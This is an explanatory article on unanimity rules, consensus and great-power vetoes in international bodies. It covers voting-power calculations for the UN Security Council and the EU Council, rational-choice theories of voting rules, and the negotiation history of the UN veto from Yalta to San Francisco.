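# Unanimity rules and great-power vetoes in international institutions

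## What are unanimity rules and great-power vetoes?

On 30 October 2026, eleven of the fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council voted for a US-drafted resolution on Western Sahara. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front seeks its independence. Russia voted against the resolution, and it failed, Xinhua reported in *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026).

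A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision by voting against it, however many others support it. In the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members, or P5, have this power: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), a resolution fails automatically if any of the five votes against it. Some other bodies give every member a veto, which is called a unanimity rule. The European Union admits new countries by unanimity, so any of its 27 governments can keep a candidate out.

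### The other voting rules

Most international decisions need less than unanimity. A supermajority is any required share of votes above one half and short of unanimity. The World Health Organization, for example, needs two thirds to amend its constitution or appoint its director-general, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The EU's supermajority rule, qualified majority voting (QMV), normally requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Fifteen governments can therefore pass a product safety law over the objections of the other twelve if they represent enough of the population.

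Under weighted voting, members hold unequal numbers of votes. In ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, the EU has about 45% of the votes and the six other members have about 9% each, in line with their contributions. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe the usual dispute over such schemes, in which rich states want votes to reflect financial contributions and poor states respond that all sovereign states are equal.

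Every supermajority rule creates a blocking minority, a group of members large enough to stop a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, slightly more than one third can block a decision. If votes are weighted and the threshold is high, a single state can have enough votes to do so alone. This is how the United States can block the most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund without a formal veto.

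A body decides by consensus when it adopts something without a vote because no member formally objects. Members may let through a text that they dislike. NATO decides this way. In March 2011, France wanted to keep political control of the air campaign over Libya outside the alliance, while Turkey wanted it inside. Turkey held up NATO's planning by withholding its agreement (Blake and Payton 2015, *Balancing design objectives*).

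Charters differ considerably in how many objections they allow before a decision no longer counts as consensus. *What Consensus?* (Gould 2016), a working paper on 219 organisations, compares several charters. In the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, one objection prevents consensus if the objecting state presents it as an obstacle to the decision. In the International Renewable Energy Agency, a decision still counts as consensus even if two members object.

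What happens when consensus fails matters even more. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, points out that in many economic bodies a lone dissenter can force a formal vote but may then lose it. Where the charter provides for no vote, consensus in effect gives every member a veto.

### Why international decisions began with consent

Unanimity was the starting point of international law, and for a long time hardly anyone thought it needed defending. Zamora traces it to two doctrines of the early diplomatic conferences, that every state had an equal voice and that nobody could bind a state without its consent. There was an equally strong practical reason for it. Conferences produced treaties, which bound only the states that accepted them, so a majority gained little by outvoting a state that could refuse the treaty. When governments drafted the Covenant of the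 League of Nations in 1919, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil still held that "all international decisions must by the nature of things be unanimous".

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by Maggi and Morelli, offers a later explanation that does not depend on the doctrine. It models a group of sovereign countries with no outside power to enforce their decisions, so a voting rule works only if the countries that lose each vote choose to comply. On that assumption, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, which would explain why it has lasted longer than the legal theory behind it.

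The first departures from unanimity came in bodies with narrow, practical tasks. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, established in 1804, used weighted votes to choose its chief inspector. Later in the century, governments set up technical unions to run services that crossed borders, and unions such as the Universal Postal Union of 1874 began to decide by majority. Unanimity was impractical for the steady flow of small regulations that a postal system needs. Forethought, drawing on Zamora, adds that governments risked little by giving up a veto over such a narrow field, and that the delegates were often technical experts, who accepted being outvoted more easily than diplomats did.

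The League of Nations, founded in 1920, extended unanimity to decisions about war and peace. Great powers had permanent seats on its Council, but any member present could veto a decision because Article 5 of the Covenant required all members present to agree, except on procedure and a few listed matters. Article 15 also excluded the disputing parties' votes from the unanimity count when the Council or the Assembly reported on their dispute.

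The League applied both rules to Japan during the conflict in Manchuria. In October 1931 the Council voted 13 to 1 to set a deadline for Japanese troops to withdraw, but Japan's own vote defeated the resolution. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1 under Article 15, which gave Japan no veto. A month later Japan announced that it was leaving the League. The founders of the UN faced roughly the same dilemma in 1945, since a state could block the organisation if it had a veto and might leave if it did not. They kept the veto for five states and denied it to the rest.

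By then the League had loosened its own unanimity rule. Zamora notes that it made more and more of its decisions through procedures that let a majority prevail.

### The Security Council and the Council of the EU

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten others, whom the UN General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a text but is willing to let it pass can abstain, which does not count as a veto. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, where any nine votes are enough.

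The five permanent members therefore cannot pass anything by themselves, since they need at least four of the elected ten. Any seven members can also block a resolution together by voting against it or abstaining. This happened minutes after the Russian veto on Western Sahara, when Russia's own draft got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. The United States cast the vote against, but as Lederer (2026) observed in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, it did not have to use its veto because the draft was six votes short. A tally of vetoes would therefore include only the first of that day's two defeats.

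The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, decides some matters by unanimity but passes most laws by qualified majority voting (QMV). A proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, needs the support of at least 55% of member states, or 15 of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. For other proposals, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 states, while the population requirement stays the same. A blocking minority based on population must include at least four states, so the three largest countries cannot stop a law on their own. Abstaining does not help a proposal pass, because the thresholds are shares of all members, not of the votes cast.

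The same ministers need unanimity on a few subjects. Kiorri's *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks* lists foreign policy, sanctions, taxation and enlargement. An abstention does not block a measure under this rule, so a government has to vote against a measure to stop it.

In the Security Council, only five states have a veto, and it covers almost all substantive decisions. In the EU, every member state has a veto, but only on the listed subjects. Malta can block a tax measure as easily as Germany can. Because of these differences, evidence from one body should be applied to the other with some care.

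### How common each rule is

In *Voting rules in international organizations*, Posner calls the variety of voting rules "bewildering", and any count of them has to simplify. Blake and Payton assembled the best-known dataset, covering 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They sorted each one by the rule its main decision-making body used for ordinary business when the organisation was founded. Forethought rounds the result to 45% majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

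An organisation's size and subject account for much of the variation in voting rules. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation outside security and economics, with no major power among its founders, has about an even chance of a unanimity rule if it has five founding members, about one in four if it has fifteen, and almost none above forty. A security mandate raises the probability by 48 percentage points. The model strongly predicts weighted voting for development banks and similar funds, presumably because they cannot operate without the states that fund them.

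The 35% figure needs a warning, though. Blake and Payton count consensus as unanimity. Gould coded the two separately and got a very different picture:

| Main rule at organisations founded in | 1960–69 | 2000–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 34% | 19% |
| Supermajority | 23% | 19% |
| Unanimity | 9% | 7% |
| Consensus | 34% | 63% |

The second column adds up to more than 100% because a charter can provide for both consensus and a voting rule. The two decades in the table cover only 35 and 43 organisations, but longer periods show the same pattern. Consensus was the main rule in 27% of the organisations founded from 1945 to 1989 and in 60% of those founded from 1990 to 2012. Formal unanimity was the least common rule, and no organisation with more than 61 members used it.

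Neither dataset clearly shows how often one state can stop a decision. The two samples share only 90 organisations, and the answer depends on how many of the consensus bodies can fall back on a vote. Payton (2010) finds that almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters but that many often decide without using them, which makes the count even less certain. In Blake and Payton's view, the rules still matter because delegates who know how a vote would come out bargain accordingly.

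### The default outcome

A veto blocks a decision and leaves in place the default outcome, which is what stands if the body fails to decide. A veto is worth more to a state when that outcome suits it better.

Western Sahara is a clear example. The UN had kept a peacekeeping mission there since 1991, and its mandate was due to expire on 31 October 2026. The American draft would have closed the mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political one, on the basis that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty was the only feasible solution. The Russian draft would have extended the existing mandate for a year. Both drafts failed, so the mandate expired the next day, which neither draft had proposed. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, blamed the states that had not supported his text, while the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, blamed the veto.

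If the mandate had been open-ended, the same votes would have left the peacekeepers in place. A veto can end a measure that needs renewal or prolong one that continues until members agree to end it, depending only on how the original decision was drafted. The EU's long-term budget is an example of the second case. Governments must adopt it unanimously, but if they fail, Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union extends the spending ceilings from the last year of the previous budget. A government that holds out can therefore freeze the budget's size but cannot shut the EU down.

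People make two broad claims about vetoes, and both came up after the vote of 30 October. The first is that vetoes protect members from domination, the ability of one state or coalition to impose decisions on others without their consent. Sidi Omar, the Polisario Front's representative at the UN, thanked Russia in similar terms for stopping a resolution that he believed would have undermined the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination. The second is that vetoes paralyse institutions, and Waltz said that Russia had prevented "historic steps toward finally ending a 50-year conflict".

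The claims that vetoes protect members and that they cause paralysis are compatible, and one vote can count as evidence for both, but a veto alone is not enough to establish either. A veto protects a member only if the others would otherwise have imposed something on it. Western Sahara fits that poorly, because the Polisario Front has no seat in the Council and nobody was threatening Russia. A veto shows paralysis only if it prevented action that did not already lack votes or will, and if the states that wanted to act had no other way to do so.

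## What does a veto protect, and what does it cost?

The best-known analysis of what a veto protects and what it costs is *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock 1962), a book about constitutions rather than international bodies. Buchanan and Tullock asked which voting rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing what the group would have to decide. Their answer depends on two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses a member expects from decisions that others take against its interests. Decision costs are the time, effort and concessions needed to reach agreement, plus the value of the good agreements that are never reached.

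Both costs depend on how many members must consent. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* begins with an extreme case, a town in which any resident can order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets the whole benefit of a smooth street but pays only a small share of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. As more residents have to agree, fewer wasteful orders get through. At unanimity, external costs reach zero, because nobody consents to a decision that leaves them worse off. Decision costs rise as more members must consent, slowly at first and then steeply as the rule approaches unanimity.

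If k is the number of members who must agree, C(k) the external costs and D(k) the decision costs, the best rule is the k that minimises C(k) + D(k). The best k depends on the subject. Where a decision could confiscate property, external costs stay high until nearly everyone must agree, so the best rule is close to unanimity. For mosquito control or fire safety, a bad decision does less damage, so a lower threshold is better. The argument gives no reason to prefer a simple majority over other thresholds. Posner and Sykes (2014), quoted in *lit review of some international organisations*, apply the same trade-off to states, with "exploitation costs" in place of external costs.

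The voting rule also affects which subjects a group is willing to decide together. Buchanan and Tullock point out that a person may prefer the harm from uncoordinated private action to a vote they could easily lose. By the same reasoning, a government might accept a common tax policy if it had a veto but refuse one that a majority could set. Some of a veto's apparent drawbacks may therefore be unavoidable if there is to be a common policy at all.

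The model assumes that its members do not know whether they will usually win or lose, and that they form no permanent coalitions. But governments negotiating a charter generally know whether they are large or small, rich or poor, and who their allies are. Buchanan and Tullock accept that a dominant group, certain of its position, would have no economic reason to choose equal rules. The model therefore explains the trade-off governments face, but it is a poor guide to the rule they will agree on.

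### Unanimity and the status quo

Buchanan and Tullock use unanimity as their benchmark because no other rule reduces external costs to zero. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* treats unanimous consent as the test of whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

Most decisions hurt somebody, but they can still win unanimous consent if those who gain compensate those who lose. Suppose a factory's smoke does more damage to its neighbours than a filter would cost. The neighbours can help pay for the filter, and the factory's owner can then agree to install it. If bargaining cost nothing, members could turn any worthwhile decision into one that everybody accepted, and unanimity would block only decisions whose losses exceeded their gains. Decision costs are therefore the only reason in the model for giving up unanimity.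 A critic of a veto who accepts this framework has to show that bargaining failed, not just that a state objected.

Critics reply that unanimity favours the status quo. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, separate two complaints that people often confuse. The first is that the rule treats options unequally. In their example, five voters decide by a two-thirds majority, so a change needs four votes and the status quo survives with two. The status quo therefore stays when three voters want a change and two do not, and it also stays if all five reverse their preferences. The second complaint is that the rule treats people unequally, because those who like the existing arrangement can impose it on everyone else, and under unanimity one person can do this alone.

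Munger and Vanberg answer on Buchanan's behalf that anyone who wants to override the dissenters needs another standard for judging which changes are legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any standard existed apart from agreement. This is a serious reply, but it doesn't address whether the starting point was fair. A state that gained its position unfairly before the charter came into force gets the same protection as one that gained it fairly.

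Rae (1975) took the criticism further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, arguing that vulnerability to the authority of others seems inescapable in political life. If the factory owner can veto a limit on smoke, for example, the neighbours go on breathing it, though they never consented to that either. A veto protects its holder from what the group might do, but not from what other members do on their own. Which danger is greater depends on what happens if the group makes no decision.

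### Holding out and linkage

Under a low threshold, if one member asks for too much, the others can look for the missing vote elsewhere. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each voter has what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource", namely consent. This creates the hold-out problem, in which a member that would gain from a decision refuses it to gain more.

Suppose a project would bring 27 states a joint gain of 100, or about 3.7 each. If every state insists on 5, their demands total 135 and the project fails, although any roughly equal division would have left them all better off. Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards of such bargaining to go to the stubborn and the apparently unreasonable. They also expect the costs of bargaining to approach infinity in large groups, once the bargains that never happen are included.

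A state that withholds consent often wants a concession on an unrelated matter. This tactic is called linkage, and EU governments have frequently used it. It is not always harmful. Governments seldom pay each other cash for votes, so a concession elsewhere may be the only practical way to compensate a state that would really lose from a decision. If the state would have gained from the decision anyway, the concession is closer to extortion. The other governments usually cannot tell which case they are in, since a state that is holding out has every reason to claim that it would lose.

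Some losses are also impossible to compensate. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf 1988) gives the examples of losses of sovereignty, which governments cannot easily value in money, and losses whose size nobody can predict. Governments may then be unable to agree on a package deal, even though the decision would benefit the group as a whole.

### Veto players and the joint-decision trap

Vetoes restrict change even when every member is honest about what it wants. Tsebelis (1995) built a general theory on this point. A veto player is any person or body that must agree to a change, such as a president, a parliamentary chamber or a member state. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players rises or as their preferences move further apart.

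Adding veto holders reduces the room for change only if their preferences fall outside the range of existing members' preferences, which becomes more likely as a body admits more members. In a simple example, three governments share a tax rate of 10% and would ideally like 14%, 16% and 20%. Each will accept any rate closer to its ideal than the present one. The first government will accept up to 18% and the other two would go higher, so all three can accept anything between 10% and 18%. If a fourth government joins and wants 12%, the upper limit falls to 14%. If a fifth joins and wants 9%, no change is possible, because the fifth wants a cut and the others want an increase. A newcomer who wanted 15% would have made no difference.

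Scharpf studied what happens to such a system over time in West German federalism, where the federal government shared many decisions with the states, or Länder, and in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. He concluded that economists who praised unanimity had overlooked what happens when governments fail to agree. When they first negotiate a common policy, a refusal leaves each of them free to act alone, so they agree only if all expect to benefit. Once the policy exists, it stays in force unless all agree to change it, so a policy that has stopped working can survive for as long as one member prefers it.

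His main example was the Community's farm policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above world levels and so produced huge surpluses and rising subsidies. West Germany paid much of the bill, though it had itself insisted on the high prices to protect its own farmers. Scharpf writes that by the time the Germans discovered how fast the costs would grow, they were already caught in a system of unanimous agreement. Members may also lose where a common system forbids them to act separately, because they can end up with neither a joint solution nor national ones.

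Scharpf called this the joint-decision trap, and he thought it also prevented its own removal. Governments under pressure to solve an urgent problem will compromise on policy, and those that hold vetoes will give up almost anything except the veto. In the 1970s the West German government needed the Länder's help to fight unemployment and inflation, and it got that help in return for giving them more money and more control over federal programmes.

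The only way out he saw was for members to put a common purpose ahead of their separate gains, but he thought such a spirit was difficult to create and easy to lose. He also doubted that the majority voting introduced by the Single European Act of 1986 would change much in practice. He was too pessimistic about that, since qualified majority voting is now the usual rule for EU laws. His argument better fits the subjects on which governments kept unanimity.

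### How likely is it that everyone agrees?

If each of n veto holders independently agrees to a proposal with probability p, they all agree with probability pⁿ. The table gives this probability for the five permanent members, for a Security Council in which all fifteen members had a veto, and for the 27 EU governments.

| Chance that each member agrees | 5 veto holders | 15 veto holders | 27 veto holders |
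|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 6% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 25% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 76% |

If 27 governments decide independently and each is 95% likely to accept a proposal, it has only a 25% chance of passing under a unanimity rule. For a 50% chance, each government would have to be about 97.5% likely to accept it. With five veto holders, 87% would be enough.

These figures assume that governments decide independently, which they do not, so they should not be read as forecasts. A proposal that suits Belgium will often suit the Netherlands for the same reasons, and allies tend to vote together. If all 27 governments always agreed or refused together, a 95% chance of approval from each would mean a 95% chance of approval from all. Rivalry has the opposite effect, because if some members refuse when others approve, and do so because the others approve, the refusals fall on different proposals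 and block more of them. With a 95% chance for each member, the true figure for 27 governments could be anywhere from zero to 95%. For five veto holders the range is only 75% to 95%, so the 77% in the table is close to the worst case.

The rule also changes the probabilities. Diplomats redraft a text until the reluctant governments can accept it, or drop it before a vote, which raises the success rate of the proposals that remain. Governments that hold out lower that rate. Whether or not governments decide independently, adding a veto holder can never make agreement on a given proposal more likely. If one government has a 50% chance of refusing, the proposal has at most a 50% chance of success, however enthusiastic the other 26 are.

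### Why sovereign states may obey no other rule

By this calculation, unanimity looks like a poor choice for any large body, but majority voting is better only if the losing states comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli model when those states will comply without outside enforcement. In the basic version, countries vote on a series of joint actions, each of which works only if every country takes part.

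In their two-country example, a joint action is worth 1 to each country, and it costs 0.5 to a country that favours it and 1.2 to a country that opposes it. If they disagree and both act anyway, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, a combined gain of 0.3. Over many decisions, both would do best if they acted whenever either wanted to, but the opponent can save 0.2 each time by refusing to take part.

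Whether the opposing country refuses depends on how much it cares about the future, because in the model a refusal ends all later cooperation. Suppose each country is equally likely to favour or oppose any action, independently of the other. Acting whenever either wants to is then worth an average of 0.2 per decision to each country, while unanimity is worth 0.125. By refusing, the opponent saves 0.2 now but gives up an average of 0.2 from every later decision. It will comply only if it values each decision at least half as much as the one before it. If it is less patient, unanimity is the best rule the two can sustain.

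Raising the majority threshold somewhat does not solve the problem, because a country that has lost a vote benefits just as much from refusing to comply whether it lost narrowly or stood alone. Only unanimity removes the temptation, since no country then has to act against its own interests. Maggi and Morelli find that majority voting is easier to sustain when governments are stable, make decisions often and tend to want the same things. Payments to the losing side also help, up to a point. If some issues matter much more than others, the best arrangement can be unanimity for the sensitive ones and majority voting for the rest, which is roughly how the EU divides them. This division also fits Blake and Payton's finding that security organisations choose unanimity more often than others.

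In the same model, some form of majority rule is almost always best when enforcement is reliable. The argument for unanimity is therefore weaker in the EU, where a court can fine governments that break the law, than in bodies with no such court. The argument is also weaker where a joint action can succeed without every member. In that version of the model, impatient states do best by letting willing members go ahead and excusing the others.

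The basic model also treats all countries as alike. In their conclusion, Maggi and Morelli suggest that if some were more powerful, the best workable rule might give only those countries a veto, because they would lose least if the organisation broke up and so would be the hardest to discipline. This resembles the Security Council's arrangement, but they offer it as an unproven intuition.

### Voting power in the Security Council

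Mathematicians have several ways of measuring how much influence a veto gives its holder. The simplest starting point is a count. If each of the Council's fifteen members votes yes or no, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations. A resolution passes in 848 of them, those in which all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. If any nine votes were enough, it would pass in 9,949. The veto thus reduces the share of winning combinations from 30% to 2.6%. These percentages don't measure how often resolutions actually pass, since the count gives France the same chance of disagreeing with Britain as with Russia.

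The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often a member's support decides the outcome. If the fifteen members declare their support one at a time, in random order, the pivotal member is the one whose support completes a winning group. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

For an elected member, that happens only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. The chance of coming ninth is 1 in 15. Of the 3,003 possible groups of eight that could come before it, 84 have the right composition. Multiplying 1/15 by 84/3,003 gives 0.19%. The ten elected members together have about 1.9% of the power, which leaves 98.1% for the permanent members, or 19.6% each. The Council's enlargement from 11 to 15 members in 1965 barely changed these shares. According to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really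 good*, the permanent members' joint share had been 98.7%, and each elected member's share fell because more elected members divided the remainder.

By this index, a permanent member is about 105 times as powerful as an elected one, but other indices give much lower ratios. The Banzhaf index ignores the order of voting and counts the winning combinations that would fail if a given member changed its vote. A permanent member is decisive in all 848 winning combinations and an elected member in 84, a ratio of about 10 to 1. The Deegan-Packel index considers only winning combinations with no votes to spare and divides the credit equally among the members of each, for a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, warns that critics of a voting rule can pick the index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters pick another.

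A more basic fault in all these calculations is that they count a permanent member's abstention as a no. *The Security Council* notes that delegates at the UN's founding conference understood abstention in much that way, but the Council's practice has been different since 1946. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, redid the arithmetic with three choices for each permanent member and two for each elected one, since an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no. Of the 248,832 possible combinations, 9,949 pass, or 4%. A plain nine-of-fifteen rule gives the same number of passing combinations, because once no permanent member votes no, every member either supports the resolution or does not, and nine must support it.

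Counting abstention as a voting option lowers a permanent member's share of power on the Banzhaf index from 16.7% to 10.4% and raises an elected member's from 1.7% to 4.8%. The ratio drops from about 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The new figures depend on treating yes, no and abstain as equally likely for a permanent member, an assumption that Felsenthal and Machover themselves call debatable. But the shift has a real basis, because nine elected members can pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstain. The power to block is still very unequal, since a permanent member could defeat every winning combination by changing its vote, while an elected member could defeat about 30% of them.

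## Why did five states get a veto at the UN, and has it protected them?

The permanent members' large share of voting power comes from a bargain that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain worked out between August 1944 and June 1945. All three wanted a veto over the use of force, but they disagreed about whether a great power should keep its veto in disputes to which it was a party.

James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, concludes that the veto had "multiple parentage". Popular accounts often say either that Stalin imposed it on reluctant Americans or that the Americans invented it to win their own Senate's approval for the UN, and James finds some truth in both. An American draft of December 1943 already listed unanimity among the great powers as one option for decisions on force. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, later wrote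 that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto.

The Soviet government had its own reasons for wanting a veto. In December 1939 the League of Nations had expelled it for invading Finland, although it held a permanent seat on the League's Council. The Covenant let the other Council members expel it without its consent, and they did so even though four members abstained, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Expelled by League Vote* recounts. Roberts (2019), in *A League of Their Own*, adds that Soviet planners blamed the League's failure on disunity among the great powers. In the 1930s Moscow had proposed letting three quarters of the League's Council order sanctions against an aggressor. But by 1945 it expected to lose most votes, since no other permanent member was communist, and it wanted a Security Council that acted only when the great powers agreed.

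### The Yalta formula

Diplomats drafted much of the UN Charter in the autumn of 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, but they did not agree on a voting rule for the Security Council. The Americans, British and Chinese wanted any party to a dispute to abstain from votes on it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, refused. On 5 December President Roosevelt proposed a compromise, which he discussed with Churchill and Stalin at Yalta, in Crimea, the following February.

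Under the Yalta formula, any seven of the Council's eleven members could decide a procedural question. Every other decision needed seven votes, including those of all the permanent members. A party to a dispute had to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but a permanent member could still veto sanctions or force in its own dispute.

Churchill explained the effect with the example of Hong Kong, then a British colony. According to Bohlen's American minutes (1945), in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, he said that if China asked for Hong Kong back, both countries would have to abstain while the Council looked for a settlement, but Britain could veto any attempt to compel it to hand the colony over. He concluded that the great powers could safely let others complain.

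Stalin worried more about complaints. He said that China would want a decision, not just a hearing, and that his colleagues in Moscow could not forget how the League had mobilised world opinion against them in 1939. Churchill and the American secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, assured him that nobody could turn the new organisation's power against a permanent member.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted the formula the next day. According to the minutes in the US State Department's *Bohlen Collection*, he said it fully guaranteed the unity of the great powers in keeping the peace. He also asked for UN seats for three, or at least two, of the Soviet republics. The conference protocol, in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, committed Britain and the United States to support seats for Ukraine and Belarus. Linking the two issues may therefore have helped to settle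 the veto, though Molotov did not openly make one depend on the other.

### The objections at San Francisco

Delegates from about fifty states met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 to finish the Charter. Dee, in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, counts twenty states that wanted to restrict the veto. Their most obvious complaint was that it contradicted the "sovereign equality" that the great powers had promised during the war. Some also feared that a fixed list of permanent members would prevent the UN from adapting as power shifted. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) finds that this objection is still current.

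The leading critic of the veto was Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's foreign minister. He accepted a veto on military action because the great powers would have to do the fighting. "We don't mind a veto on a shooting-match," he told reporters. But he objected to a veto on talking, and his amendments would have kept the veto for economic and military sanctions while removing it from the peaceful settlement of disputes.

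The veto's scope was also unclear. Forde and Evatt (1945), in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, told their government that when New Zealand asked the four sponsoring governments (Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States) about it in May, only Britain replied. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, said that in his personal opinion the veto would not block an investigation. On 22 May the smaller states submitted 23 written questions.

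The sponsors answered in a joint statement in June, which France later supported. They argued that the permanent members could not be expected to take on the duty of keeping the peace "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". They said the veto had to extend beyond the use of force to investigations and recommendations, which might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. In their discussions, the sponsors had not adopted Cadogan's opinion.

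The smaller states did win the right to a hearing. Molotov had insisted that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. The US State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union* reproduces a telegram in which Stettinius objected that the Soviet government had accepted full discussion at Yalta. Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, raised the matter on 6 June with Stalin, who called it insignificant and gave way immediately. Stettinius later wrote that there would have been no UN if Stalin had backed Molotov.

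The great powers would not compromise on the rest of the veto. Senator Tom Connally, a member of the American delegation, told the other delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report, "We tore up the charter!" By his own account, he then tore up his copy of the draft and threw the scraps on the table. The committee approved the veto on 20 June by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and 15 abstentions.

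James concludes that the UN could not have existed without at least three vetoes, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Vetoes for France and China were less certain. France signalled before the conference that it would decline a permanent seat, then changed its mind, partly because a veto would let it keep the Council out of its colonial affairs. Britain wanted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe, and the United States wanted China to play the same role in Asia. For a while Roosevelt also considered a seat for Brazil.

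The threat to abandon the Charter was probably sincere, but nobody found out how much of the veto the great powers needed. Under Evatt's plan, they could still have blocked any sanctions or military action against themselves. The argument for a broader veto, that an investigation could start a chain of events leading to enforcement, is weak because enforcement would require another vote, which a permanent member could veto. Stalin gave a better reason at Yalta, that condemnation does damage even when no sanctions follow. Neither argument explains why the veto also covers admission to the UN. Vetoes used to block admission made up about a fifth of all public vetoes by September 2025, according to *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025).

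### How Article 27 works

The Yalta formula became Article 27 of the Charter. The only later change raised the required majority from seven votes to nine when the Council grew.

The Council must first decide whether a question is procedural, such as what to put on its agenda, or substantive, and members can vote on this if they disagree. When the smaller states asked at San Francisco who would decide, the sponsors replied that this preliminary question was itself substantive, so the veto applied to it. A permanent member can therefore use a "double veto", first to have a question classed as substantive and then to defeat it.

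Gromyko used the double veto in 1946, when Evatt wanted to keep the question of Franco's Spain on the Council's agenda. According to Time's *U.N. Birthday*, Gromyko vetoed the resolution, the Council decided by 8 votes to 2 that he had no right to do so, and he vetoed that decision too. Unlimited use of the double veto would have left little of the exception for procedural questions. But the practice fell out of use, and James notes that the Council has not voted since 1959 on whether a question was procedural.

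Substantive Security Council decisions need "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires all five to vote in favour. One commentator in 1946 assumed that a permanent member's absence or abstention would defeat a resolution. But permanent members soon began to abstain, and the United Nations listed early cases in an annex to its commentary on the article containing this rule. The Council treated those resolutions as adopted.

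The International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) confirmed the practice. The Council had asked the court about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained from the vote on it. The judges rejected this argument because Council members, and the permanent ones in particular, had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as not blocking a resolution, and the UN's members generally accepted this.

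### The duty to abstain

Practice has also changed Article 27 in the permanent members' favour. Its last clause requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not from votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. Churchill used Hong Kong to illustrate this distinction.

States observed the rule at first. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. A later study found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina cited the rule when it abstained in 1960, as the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Abstentions citing the rule have been extremely rare since.

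The wording made the rule easy to evade. A state can deny that it is a party, or call the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute. It can also argue that a resolution belongs under Chapter VII, since drafters often leave the chapter vague to get a resolution adopted. The permanent members have little reason to challenge one another. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member mentioned the duty to abstain when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members may have worried about their own votes in future disputes.

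Russia's vetoes over its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived interest in the rule. The Pact for the Future, a UN declaration of September 2024, calls for full adherence to it. At a Council debate in November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council, some speaking for groups of states, asked members to observe it, but no Council member joined them. The legal case rests on one scholar, Akira Kato, who argues that repeated objections show states never agreed to let the duty lapse. The moral case is the old principle that nobody should judge their own cause.

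The General Assembly could define a "party to a dispute", or ask the International Court of Justice to do so. Drafters in the Council could also cite Chapter VI explicitly, which would make the duty to abstain harder to evade. None of these steps would force a permanent member to comply. Even full compliance would have a limited effect, because a state that had to abstain on a proposed settlement could still veto sanctions against itself. The main effect would be to let the Council condemn a permanent member and recommend terms to it, which Stalin feared and which would still matter to Ukraine.

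### Did the veto keep the great powers in?

The United States never joined the League of Nations. Japan, Germany and Italy left it, and the Soviet Union was expelled. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined the UN, and none has left. Security Council Report calls the veto the condition for the UN's creation. The jurist Richard Goldstone, quoted by James, sees "no question" that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would have stayed out without it.

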